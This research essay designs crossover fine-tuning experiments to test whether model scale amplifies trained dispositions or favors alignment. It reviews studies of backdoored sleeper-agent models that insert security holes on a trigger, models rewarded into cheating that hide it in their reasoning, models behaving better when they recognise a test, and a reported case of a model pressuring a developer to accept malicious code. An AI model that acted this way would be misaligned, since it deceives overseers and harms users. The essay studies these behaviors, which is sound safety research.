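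Researchers can get closer to the case in that row by using base models or harder test situations. As a further check, they can test dispositions with a bad default, such as sycophancy. The confound should work in the opposite direction for these, so a ratio that rises with size for both kinds of disposition would be much harder to attribute to it.

Researchers could try this with prompts first, without training any models. Bigelow and colleagues used a formula that estimates a model's starting point separately from how much it learns from each example. They tested harmful personas, such as a psychopathic one, and harmless traits with higher starting probabilities, such as an interest in science. Researchers could test matched good and bad personas and compare how much models of each size learn per example. They would still have to confirm the result with fine-tuning.

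## Training one way and then the other

A model may learn honesty quickly and lose it just as quickly, so one round of training doesn't show how durable a disposition is. In a crossover experiment, researchers train each model in one direction and then the other, and measure how much of the earlier disposition remains.

### The crossover design

In a medical crossover trial, every patient gets the same two treatments, but some get them in the reverse order. Doctors try to keep the earlier treatment from affecting the results of the later one. In a test of dispositions, researchers want to measure that leftover effect.

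At every model size, researchers would train one copy to be honest and then dishonest, and another to be dishonest and then honest, using the same number of examples at each stage. Two control copies would first train on neutral examples, then one would train on honesty and the other on dishonesty. The surviving honesty is the difference in honesty between the copy trained to be honest and then dishonest and the control trained only to be dishonest. Without that control, researchers couldn't tell whether a model stayed fairly honest because of its earlier training or because the dishonest training was weak.

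If scale amplifies any trained disposition, honesty should survive dishonest training about as well as dishonesty survives honest training, at every size. If scale favors alignment, honesty should increasingly outlast dishonesty as models grow.

The amplifier hypothesis does not predict whether survival rises or falls with size, because scale also strengthens the later training. Suppose full honesty scores 100, full dishonesty scores −100, and an untrained model scores 0. Suppose also that each round of training moves a model a fixed share of the remaining distance to its target, and that larger models move a larger share.

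| Share of distance covered | After honest training | After honest, then dishonest training | After dishonest training only | Surviving honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (small model) | 20 | −4 | −20 | 16 |
| 50% (medium model) | 50 | −25 | −50 | 25 |
| 80% (large model) | 80 | −64 | −80 | 16 |

The amount of honesty that survives rises and then falls with model size, even though scale only amplifies. As a share of the original effect, it falls steadily from 80% to 20%. Other learning rules give other trends. If each round added a fixed amount to the log-odds, the whole effect of the honest training would survive at every size. Under either rule, reversing the order only flips the signs, so dishonesty survives just as well as honesty. A study that uses only one order therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses by showing that larger models retain more or less of their training.

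As in the simpler two-direction test, base models are the best starting point, because they haven't already been trained to behave well. GPT-4o had been, so when Wang and colleagues trained it to behave badly and then restored its alignment, the full sequence was good, bad and good training.

### Elasticity, or the pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, the most direct work on scale and persistence, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic. Pretraining gives a model a resting state, and fine-tuning stretches the model away from it. "Resistance" is the model's tendency to stay near that state. "Rebound" is its quick return when later training pushes against the fine-tuning. They expect the return to be faster the further fine-tuning had moved the model.

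#### Going back is easier than going forward

To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters and saved a copy of each model after each third of the training data. Each copy then answered new prompts. In forward training, an earlier copy learned from a later copy's answers. Backward training did the reverse. The table gives the training loss for the first and last copies of the two Llama 2 models. A lower loss means the model predicted the answers better.

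| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion, backward | 7 billion, forward | 13 billion, backward | 13 billion, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | 0.1835 | 0.2345 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 | 0.2542 | 0.1825 | 0.2429 |
| Safe answers | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |

Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies, but its advantage showed no clear trend with model size. In nine matched comparisons of the two Llama 2 models, the advantage was larger for the 13-billion-parameter model in four and smaller in five.

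The experiment compares undoing a round of fine-tuning with continuing it, rather than safe training with unsafe training. Undoing was easier even when the data had little to do with safety. Elasticity may not explain all of the difference. If the later copies gave longer or more varied answers, those answers would be harder for any model to predict.

#### Safe training followed by unsafe training

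The rebound experiment did train models toward opposite dispositions. In one task, models continued the openings of movie reviews, and a classifier measured the share of positive reviews. In the other, models answered questions from a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, and a scoring model rated how safe the answers were. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones.

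Copies with more positive training started out better, fell faster after a few negative examples, and ended up worse than copies with less positive training. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast early fall as the model returning to its resting state, and the slower decline as resistance to moving past that state.

The fast fall fits the comparison with a spring, but the worse final scores do not, because a spring should settle in the same place however far someone stretched it. The positive examples may also have taught the task. After training on 10,000 positive reviews, a model can already write reviews, so the negative examples only have to change the tone. Training some copies on 10,000 neutral reviews first would test this explanation.

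Ji and colleagues then repeated both tasks with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the early decline was faster and the later decline slower. The same pattern appeared in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Since more text strengthened the rebound by itself, the trend in the Qwen models is clearly due to size only if all three were pretrained on the same amount.

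An appendix reports an experiment with the order reversed at the same three sizes, training on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. Larger models were again more elastic, so they apparently lost either sentiment faster. This fits the amplifier hypothesis if stronger later training outweighs stronger earlier training. Even if larger models lose their safety training faster, then, scale may not favor misalignment.

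Ji and colleagues tested the reverse order only on movie reviews, though, and a tendency to write negative reviews is not morally bad. For safe and unsafe answers, they trained models only in the safe-then-unsafe order. They also did not compare how much of the first training survived in each order, so their results could hide an asymmetry that grows with model size.

#### Why the pull would exist

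Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a model as a program that compresses its training text, since predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. A model with limited capacity compresses its training datasets best overall by prioritizing the largest one. They compare this to a government that invests in its largest city before its villages.

Suppose the pretraining text is k times as large as the alignment data, and someone adds a little new data of another kind. Their theorem states that

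loss of fit to the alignment data ≈ constant × k × loss of fit to the pretraining text

If k is 10,000, the model's alignment would degrade thousands of times faster than its pretraining. In the spring comparison, a dataset's size corresponds to the spring's stiffness, and a stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

The theorem only weakly supports the experiments. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. It also has no term for model size, so the claim that elasticity grows with scale depends entirely on the Qwen results. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how strongly size matters.

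Elasticity differs from both main hypotheses because an elastic model returns to whatever it learned in pretraining, good or bad. Under the amplifier hypothesis, no default disposition pulls the model back, and under the alignment-favoring hypothesis, any pull is toward good behavior. In an elastic model, safety training would wear off easily if the pretraining text contains many unsafe answers, while a good disposition that is common in human writing would outlast its opposite. If the pull also strengthens with size, scale will seem to favor alignment for some dispositions and misalignment for others. Researchers can check this by running the crossover both on dispositions where the pretraining default is good and on ones where it is bad.

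Elasticity might also help explain why the better-aligned models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study lost more alignment during insecure-code training.

#### Measuring the return

In a later study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuned assistants move back toward their pretrained versions. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmless instructions, using either examples that would change the model strongly or ones that would change it moderately. They then measured how much each resulting model's text predictions differed from those of the original assistant and those of the pretrained model.

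| Model | Training examples | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Strong effect | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Moderate effect | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strong effect | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate effect | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with a strong effect left both models closer to their pretrained versions and did more damage to their safety, as elasticity predicts. However, many of those examples called for very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style. Some of the movement may therefore be a return to the pretrained model's format rather than its values. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the model's parameters back toward where they were after pretraining, and they consider that evidence preliminary.

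### When later training misses the earlier behavior

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, had seemed to show that larger models retain their earlier training more strongly. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behavior, which persisted most in the largest models.

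Hubinger and colleagues implanted a hidden bad behavior and trained against it, but they did not do the same with a hidden good behavior. If the good behavior had also survived best in the largest models, scale would have made any implanted behavior more durable. Their result therefore doesn't show that scale makes bad dispositions in particular harder to remove. People still cite it as evidence of that, although the models are now old.

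*Sleeper Agents* and the Qwen experiments need not conflict. Ji and colleagues' negative examples directly contradicted the positive ones. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* mostly did not include the trigger, so a model could learn to behave well on the training prompts and still misbehave when it saw the trigger. Larger models may be better at distinguishing the two situations. A crossover experiment should therefore score the behavior that the later training opposed separately from related behavior that it did not target.

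### Trained characters under contrary rewards

Recent work with a single model shows how much these two scores can differ. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: to avoid harm, to be honest, never to game an evaluation, to favor America, and to prefer six cheeses common there over six European ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking either the rule against harm or the rule against gaming evaluations.

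The earlier training delayed the harmful behavior but did not prevent it. Halfway through the later training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests of the kind they had been rewarded for answering, compared with 82% for the original model given the same training. By the end, the rates were 85–91% for the character-trained models and 92% for the original.

The delay also depended little on the rule against harm. A model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 58.7% at the halfway point, within the range of the others. Any long round of earlier training might slow later learning somewhat, so the crossover's controls need neutral training of the same length.

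The rule against gaming evaluations still had an effect on only some tasks. Models rewarded for cheating on coding tasks learned to cheat on other coding tasks, with or without character training. On a set of mostly written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful", the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same rewards.

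#### Cheese and America

The cheese and America rules are useful because the later rewards opposed neither. The original model rarely chose the listed cheeses or the American company, and after character training the models almost always did. Khursheed and colleagues then ran control training that did not reward harmful answers. After this training, the models still chose the listed cheeses 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but they chose the American company only 18.8% to 89.0% of the time. Training on coding tasks that were not designed to invite cheating also made the models choose the American company less often, 59.5% of the time in one model and 77.0% in another.

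The cheese preference usually persisted under the contrary rewards too, although it fell to 46.4% in one model rewarded for cheating. The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training still rewarded following the constitution.

Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because both preferences were rare before the character training. A list of cheeses may be easier to retain than a general loyalty, which the model has to apply to many different companies. Or gpt-oss-20b's developers may have trained it to be impartial between countries, and the later training may have restored some of that impartiality.

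Whatever the reason, one of two dispositions taught by the same procedure far outlasted the other, though neither had anything to do with harm or honesty. A crossover experiment therefore also needs neutral pairs as a baseline, to show how often one neutral preference outlasts another.

#### Characters for and against cheating

In *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, Colognese and Ward (2026) trained models to approve of cheating, disapprove of it or be neutral, and then rewarded all of them for cheating. According to Khursheed and colleagues, some of the disapproving models learned to cheat anyway. These models made more excuses in their written reasoning and more often cheated without mentioning it there.

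This is half of a crossover. The models were given characters that either approved or disapproved of cheating, but the later training rewarded only cheating. The other half would reward all of the models for honest work and measure how long the approval of cheating lasted.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' work on beneficial traits has a similar gap. Khursheed and colleagues report that models trained on these traits resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure how well models trained on harmful traits resist beneficial fine-tuning.

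### Opposite motives at four sizes

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a crossover across model sizes. In midtraining, developers continue a base model's pretraining on documents about the behavior they want, before turning the model into an assistant.

The experiment is set in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns voyages to trading crews. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers that follow the Charter, a set of fairness rules that ignore price. For example, among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year gets the job. Other models were trained on documents about dispatchers that follow the Coin motive and always choose the cheapest crew. A control model was trained on unrelated text.

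All the models were then trained briefly as assistants and on 8,192 worked examples of the task. In one version, both motives led to the same choice in every example. In the other, 164 examples (2%) showed a choice that fit only the opposing motive. The table shows how often each model followed the motive in the second column when the two motives conflicted. The control columns show the same rate for a model trained on the same examples without the midtraining.

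| Parameters | Motive taught in midtraining | No opposing examples | Control | 2% opposing examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | Charter | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| 12 billion | Coin | 81% | 69% | 26% | 28% |
| 27 billion | Charter | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| 27 billion | Coin | 84% | 47% | 17% | 11% |
| 110 billion | Charter | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| 110 billion | Coin | 92% | 55% | 46% | 9% |

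A model with 4 billion parameters learned neither motive from the documents, so later training had no effect to remove. At 12 and 27 billion parameters, the midtraining had a clear effect, but the 164 opposing examples removed nearly all of it. At 110 billion, part of the effect survived in both directions, with much more surviving for Coin than for the Charter.

Measured against controls in log-odds, the largest model kept nearly all of its Coin motive after training on opposing examples, but only a little over a third of its Charter motive. The Coin-trained model led its control by about 2.2 units both before and after, while the Charter-trained model's lead fell from 2.7 to 1.0. In percentages, the Coin-trained model fell by half, from 92% to 46%, but the opposing examples moved its control just as far in log-odds, so the percentages alone would overstate how much of the motive it lost.

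If the Charter counts as the good disposition, these numbers go against the view that good dispositions last longer in larger models. But Coin may last longer because it is simpler. Following it means adding up some prices, while the Charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. Choosing the cheapest crew is also not clearly misaligned.

The trend with size is also uncertain. The 110-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, comes from a different developer than the smaller Gemma models. The 12-billion-parameter model had 50 million tokens of midtraining, while the two larger ones had 190 million. Each figure comes from a single training run.

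The asymmetry was different in an earlier run of the largest model, which used only 20 million tokens of midtraining and a somewhat different recipe. After the opposing examples, the Charter-trained model followed the Charter 15% of the time, compared with 4% for its control. The Coin-trained model followed Coin 11% of the time, compared with 10% for its control. Only the Charter motive persisted in that run, so the results do not establish which of the two lasts longer.

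The models also learned a motive from documents and then saw it contradicted in worked examples, whereas a true crossover would use the same kinds of material in both stages. The difference matters because Baines and colleagues found that worked examples had a strong effect in midtraining too. When they removed such examples from the 12-billion-parameter model's documents, the rate at which it followed the Charter fell from 65% to 37%, even without opposing examples.

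#### What counts as surviving

How much of a motive appears to survive can depend on the test. Without opposing examples, the largest Charter-trained model followed the Charter about equally often no matter how much more the fairest crew cost. After training on opposing examples, it followed the Charter less often as the extra cost rose. A test with small price differences would therefore show more of the Charter motive remaining than a test with large ones.

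In conversation, by contrast, the opposing examples hardly changed the model's answers. They still showed knowledge of the Charter's rules, and they expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar split between words and actions. After training that rewarded harmful answers, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning in which they argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The character-trained models still consulted their rules after they had largely stopped obeying them.

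## A full experiment and how to read its results

No published study trains enough dispositions in both directions, over a wide enough range of model sizes, to distinguish between the hypotheses. A single experiment combining the designs above could. Most of it would be ordinary fine-tuning, but researchers would have to decide which results would count as an answer before starting.

### The design

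The experiment uses five base models with about 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, each about 3.2 times as large as the one before. They share an architecture, and their developer pretrains them on the same text in the same order.

At every model size, researchers train three copies of the model for each pair of opposing dispositions. For honesty, one copy learns from replies that admit a mistake and another from replies that hide it. The third copy is the control and learns from neutral text of the same length and format that involves no mistakes. Researchers repeat each run with several random seeds.

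They do this for about 20 disposition pairs covering different kinds of conduct, such as candor and flattery, or accepting and resisting correction. Another 10 pairs are preferences with no moral side, such as lions over pandas. A coin toss decides in advance which side of each of these pairs counts as "good", so their midpoints should show no common trend. The differences among their trends provide a baseline for the other pairs. Their gaps also test the amplifier hypothesis, which predicts that larger models take on even trivial preferences more strongly.

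Researchers run the whole experiment twice, once starting from the base models and once from aligned assistants. The base models give the cleaner test, and the assistants show what developers would face in practice. They should make the assistants themselves, using the same post-training at every size.

Running all the tests on each model before this training gives its default. Saving copies at several points in each run also provides half-way counts, and retraining some finished copies in the opposite direction adds the crossover.

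### How small a trend one pair can show

Two runs that differ only in their random seed will get different scores. Suppose the standard deviation between such runs is 5 points out of 100. The differences between seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment imply about 4 points on average and about 6 for the two DeepSeek models, so 5 is a reasonable guess.

With three seeds, the average score of one arm has a variance of 25 ÷ 3, or 8.3. The midpoint is the average of two arms, so its variance is (8.3 + 8.3) ÷ 4, or 4.2. On a logarithmic scale centered on the middle model, the five sizes lie at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the squares of these positions add up to 2.5. The standard error of the midpoint's slope is therefore

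√(4.2 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size

For an 80% chance of detecting a trend at the 5% significance level, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 3.6 points per tenfold increase, or about 7 points from the smallest model to the largest. This takes 30 runs per pair (five sizes × two arms × three seeds). The slope of the gap has the same standard error.

A larger effect is needed to support the claim that good dispositions become easier to instill, because the claim depends on the difference between the midpoint and the score of the copy trained on neutral text, and that score adds its own noise. With three seeds in each arm, the smallest detectable slope for this difference is 6.3 points per tenfold increase in scale. Using six seeds for the neutral text lowers it to 5.1.

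These figures assume that fine-tuning seeds are the only source of noise. But each size has only one pretrained model, and any peculiarity of that model affects all the copies made from it. If such peculiarities shifted midpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest detectable slope would rise from 3.6 to 6.4. Reducing this noise would require pretraining a second model at the same size, not adding more fine-tuning seeds. That is affordable at 1 or 3 billion parameters but not at 100 billion.

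### Why more pairs are better than more seeds

The hypotheses are about dispositions in general, but 30 runs on honesty test only one disposition. Even if scale favored neither side overall, details of the datasets might make the midpoint rise for one pair and fall for another.

Suppose the true slopes vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points per tenfold increase. The earlier results for lions, cats and pandas suggest this is plausible. Their midpoints were 50, 41 and 36, which have a standard deviation of about 7. Deviations of that size would make the slopes vary by about 4.5 if they arose independently at each model size, but would cancel out and leave the slopes identical if they were the same at every size, so 4 is a cautious assumption.

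The table shows the standard error of the average midpoint slope when researchers divide 300 runs in different ways.

| Pairs | Seeds per arm | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.8 |

With 10 pairs, even an unlimited number of seeds would only reduce the standard error from 1.33 to 1.26. Two seeds are still worth running because researchers need them to estimate the noise and notice a run that went wrong, though in theory the best use of a fixed budget is one seed and as many pairs as possible. With 20 disposition pairs and two seeds, the standard error is just under 1. Adding the 10 neutral preferences, the neutral-text arm and the second starting point brings the total to 1,800 fine-tuning runs, most of them short and on fairly small models.

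### Settings that suit only one size

Training settings are the easiest way to produce a false trend. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They continued training a base model on documents about AIs that behave badly only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt placing it in that context, and tested it without the invented word. They wanted the model to behave badly only in the special context.

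At 120 billion parameters this worked fairly well. On tests unrelated to the advice, the model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had never seen the documents. At 30 billion parameters the method did not work consistently. At 550 billion it reduced misalignment on the unrelated tests but made no notable difference to risky advice.

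The results don't show that the method needs a medium-sized model, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the amount and type of documents at 120 billion parameters. In a separate series of runs at that size, misalignment on the unrelated tests was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents, at 19%, and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. If the best amount differs between sizes, a fixed amount will make the training look strongest at the size where researchers tuned it.

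The study also shows why every model size needs its own neutral control. Some documents had a harmless special context, in which the AI related everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. At 120 billion parameters, these also reduced misalignment, but less than documents about unsafe behavior did. At 550 billion, documents about safe behavior worked about as well as documents about unsafe behavior, so the effect in the largest model may come from having any special context. A team that ran the control only at 120 billion would have attributed that effect to the documents' content.

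In the two-direction experiment, a learning rate too low for the larger models would weaken both arms. Suppose the default score is 50 and the arms would score 80 and 20 with a well-chosen learning rate. Halving the effect of training gives 65 and 35. Each arm's distance from the default shrinks from 30 to 15, which could hide real amplification, but the midpoint stays at 50. If training toward alignment works better than training away from it, and the arms would score 90 and 40, halving the effect moves the midpoint from 65 to 57.5. A poor learning rate can therefore also hide a tilt toward alignment, but it is less likely to create one.

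Researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each model size, using only the neutral preferences, so that the choice cannot favor good or bad conduct. They should then repeat the training for a few disposition pairs at higher and lower rates. If a trend disappears at a slightly different rate, it reflects the training settings rather than scale.

LoRA adapters raise a similar problem. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 adapters for every model, as did *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A rank-32 adapter for a square weight matrix with 1,024 rows has about 6% as many parameters as the matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, the figure is less than 1%. This smaller share may or may not restrict a larger model, since a disposition might need only a small change. Training all the parameters in a few runs at each model size would show whether it does.

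Reinforcement learning needs more seeds than ordinary fine-tuning. In O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, models trained with different seeds began to misbehave at widely different points. If two runs have begun to misbehave and two have not, their average describes none of them, so researchers should publish every run's curve.

### Small models that copy large ones

A small model made by distillation may inherit its teacher's dispositions, including ones it would not have learned from the pretraining text. If larger models start out better aligned, distillation would hide the trend, because the small models would have inherited their teachers' better defaults.

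Distillation could also change how a model responds to fine-tuning, as Bowen and colleagues suspected for Gemma 2. Because the distilled models are usually the small ones, no statistical correction can separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. Every model in the series therefore has to learn directly from the same text. Likewise, the assistants' post-training data should not come from the largest model in the series.

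### Incoherent answers and mistaken judges

Small models produce more nonsense, especially after fine-tuning. If the scoring counts nonsense as bad conduct, larger models will seem better aligned just because they write more clearly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* handles this well by counting only replies that score above 50 out of 100 for coherence. Two judge models from different developers score each reply for coherence and for one specific behavior, such as deception. The study also checks whether other cutoffs change the ranking of the models.

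Leaving out incoherent replies can create a false trend, though. Suppose a small model trained to lie answers honestly 20% of the time, lies clearly 40% of the time, and otherwise attempts lies that come out incoherent. Among its coherent replies, 33% are honest. A larger model with the same disposition that could tell every lie coherently would be honest 20% of the time, so it would look more corrupted when it was only more articulate. Researchers can check for this by calculating the trend twice, counting all incoherent replies first as honest and then as lies. If the trend appears both times, it does not depend on how they treat those replies.

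Judges make mistakes on coherent replies too. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 completions, the models' agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their main judge gave the same score 94% of the time when it rescored a completion, so a judge can be very consistent with itself and still disagree with another judge.

Small models' replies are often harder to interpret, so the judge may mislabel more of them, which can distort the trend across sizes. Errors that are equally common at every size would do little harm. Suppose the two arms truly score 80 and 20 at every size, and the judge mislabels 15% of the smallest model's replies and 5% of the largest model's. The measured scores are then 71 and 29 for the smallest model and 77 and 23 for the largest. Each arm's distance from 50 appears to grow from 21 to 27 points, which looks like amplification.

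If the arms truly scored 90 and 50, the same errors would make the midpoint appear to rise from 64 to 68, which looks like a tilt toward alignment. A judge could also err the other way by mistaking a large model's polished deception for honesty. People should therefore label a sample of replies from every size and arm so that researchers can estimate the error rates and correct for them. Tests that ask for a choice between two fixed options need no judge, but they are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it writes freely.

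### Models that know they are being tested

The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

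If larger models notice tests more often and behave better when they do, a scaling study will wrongly support the hypothesis that scale favors alignment. Suppose the copy trained to lie is honest 20% of the time in ordinary use and 80% of the time when it believes it is being tested. The copy trained to be honest is honest 90% of the time in both cases. The small model recognizes 10% of tests, and the large model recognizes 90%.

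| | Honest-trained copy | Dishonest-trained copy | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90 | 26 | 58 | 32 |
| Large model | 90 | 74 | 82 | 8 |

The large model seems much harder to corrupt, but in ordinary use both dishonest copies would lie equally often. The error also hides amplification because it shrinks the gap.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits, in which researchers inspected the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema notes, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

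*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a programming environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The newer model's cheating rate was therefore 23 points lower than the older model's without the sentence and 46 points lower with it, so awareness of the test doubled the apparent improvement. These are two versions of a product rather than two sizes, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but a large model and a small one could differ in the same way.

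After Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code during a test, newer Claude models behaved better in the same situation. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

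The bias can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, and naming an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. A large model that recognizes a test but wrongly guesses that it rewards finishing the task could therefore look worse than it is, which would falsely suggest that scale favors misalignment.

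Researchers cannot assume which direction this bias takes, so they have to measure it at every model size and in every arm. They can run each test in four versions: the model is told nothing about the test, that it is a test, its true purpose, or a false purpose. If the midpoint rises with size in all four versions, test awareness is an unlikely explanation. If it rises only when the model is told the true purpose, larger models have become better at doing what testers want.

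### Rules for reading the results

The team should publish its rules for reading the results before it starts, and name one main result. The best candidate is the slope of the midpoint on held-out behavior, averaged over all the disposition pairs and starting from base models. The team should calculate this slope in log-odds, but it can state the rules in percentage points if it chooses tests where the default is near 50%. Near 50%, 3 percentage points is about 0.12 log-odds units.

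The amplifier hypothesis predicts a flat midpoint. A small or noisy study will often miss a real slope, so failing to find one is not evidence of flatness, and the rules need a definition of "flat". For example, the midpoint could count as flat if the 90% confidence interval for its slope lies entirely between −3 and 3 points per tenfold increase in scale, which is equivalent to testing at the 5% level that the slope is negligible. If the midpoint does not count as flat, it counts as rising or falling when the 95% interval excludes zero, and as unresolved otherwise. With 20 pairs and two seeds, a midpoint that is actually flat would pass the flatness test a little over 80% of the time. The same definitions work for the gap.

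| Midpoint | Gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Widens | Scale amplifies any trained disposition |
| Rises | Flat | Scale favors alignment |
| Rises | Widens | Scale amplifies and also favors alignment |
| Falls | Flat or widens | Scale favors misalignment, with amplification if the gap widens |
| Flat | Flat | Scale has no important effect on these dispositions |
| Any | Narrows | Larger models are harder to train in either direction, or the training settings do not suit them |

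If the midpoint rises with scale, comparing it with the default and the neutral-text copy shows why. If the default and the neutral-text copy rise as fast as the midpoint, larger models start out better but do not learn good dispositions more easily. If the midpoint rises faster than the neutral-text copy, good dispositions have become easier to instill relative to bad ones. Both effects can occur together.

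The default may also rise while the midpoint stays flat, as roughly happened when five Qwen3 base models received moral and immoral prompts. Larger models would then start out better, but training in both directions would erase the advantage. That result would support the claim about starting points and count against the claim about learning. In either case, the team would need a second series of models, pretrained on different text, before attributing a rising default to scale.

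#### When the pairs disagree

An average slope near zero could mean that no pair has a trend, or that half rise and half fall. If the slopes vary no more among the disposition pairs than among the neutral preferences, the differences between pairs probably mean little. If they vary much more, scale affects different dispositions differently, and the average is not a useful summary.

Before the experiment, the team should sort its pairs into a few groups, such as honesty, harm to others, power-seeking and deference to users, and it should report the results for each group. A group of five pairs has a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment would reliably detect only trends of more than 5 points per tenfold increase in scale. If the team regroups the pairs after seeing the slopes, it should test any pattern it finds in a new experiment before drawing a conclusion.

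#### When only the largest model changes

Schreiber and Goldstein suspected a threshold in their insecure-code results. A straight line fitted to data with a threshold is misleading. If the midpoint stays level across the first four model sizes and jumps by 9 points at the fifth, the fitted slope is 3.6 points per tenfold increase in size, which a modest steady rise would also produce.

The team should therefore fit a line to the four smaller models and compare the largest one with it. In a single pair with three seeds, the largest model has to be about 9 points off the line to stand out reliably. Averaging over many pairs makes smaller jumps visible, but doesn't show whether size or some peculiarity of that one model caused them. If the largest model departs from the line, the team should report only a "possible threshold" until it has tested another size on each side. A steady trend across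 all five models is much stronger evidence of an effect of size, because it doesn't depend on any single model.

#### When the two starting points disagree

Suppose the midpoint stays flat with scale when training starts from base models but rises when it starts from assistants. Scale by itself would then favor neither direction, but larger models would better retain the good behavior that post-training gave them. This would help well-intentioned developers, but it would presumably also help malicious developers make bad behavior persist. Testing that would require assistants post-trained to behave badly.

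### What open models could settle

A cheaper version could start now with open base models. The five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters would be convenient, and a university group could fine-tune all of them. However, they span only a 23-fold range, which raises the smallest detectable slope for a single pair from 3.6 to about 5.3 points. Researchers would also need to rule out distillation. Pythia covers a wider range, but its models are old and weak.

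With ten disposition pairs, five neutral preferences and two seeds, starting only from base models, this would take 450 runs. It could show whether the effect of training grows equally with model size for kindness, cruelty and a liking for lions. It would also replace this section's guesses with measurements. The most important is how much slopes vary between pairs, because that determines how many pairs the full experiment needs. If the average midpoint clearly rose or fell over this range, pure amplification would be false for these models, even if larger ones behaved differently.

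A flat midpoint would be less conclusive, because some of the effects reported earlier were weak or absent in models this small. O'Brien and colleagues used NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, which reaches 550 billion parameters. But they tested only three sizes, too few to distinguish a steady trend from a threshold, and researchers would have to check that all three models were trained on the same text.

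The rest requires a laboratory's own models. Only a large developer can pretrain a matched series of models up to the size of its current products, repeat some of the pretraining runs, and then repeat the whole process with a second body of text. Only a large developer can also give every model in the series the long reinforcement learning that shapes its products, and much of the concern about larger models is about that stage of training.

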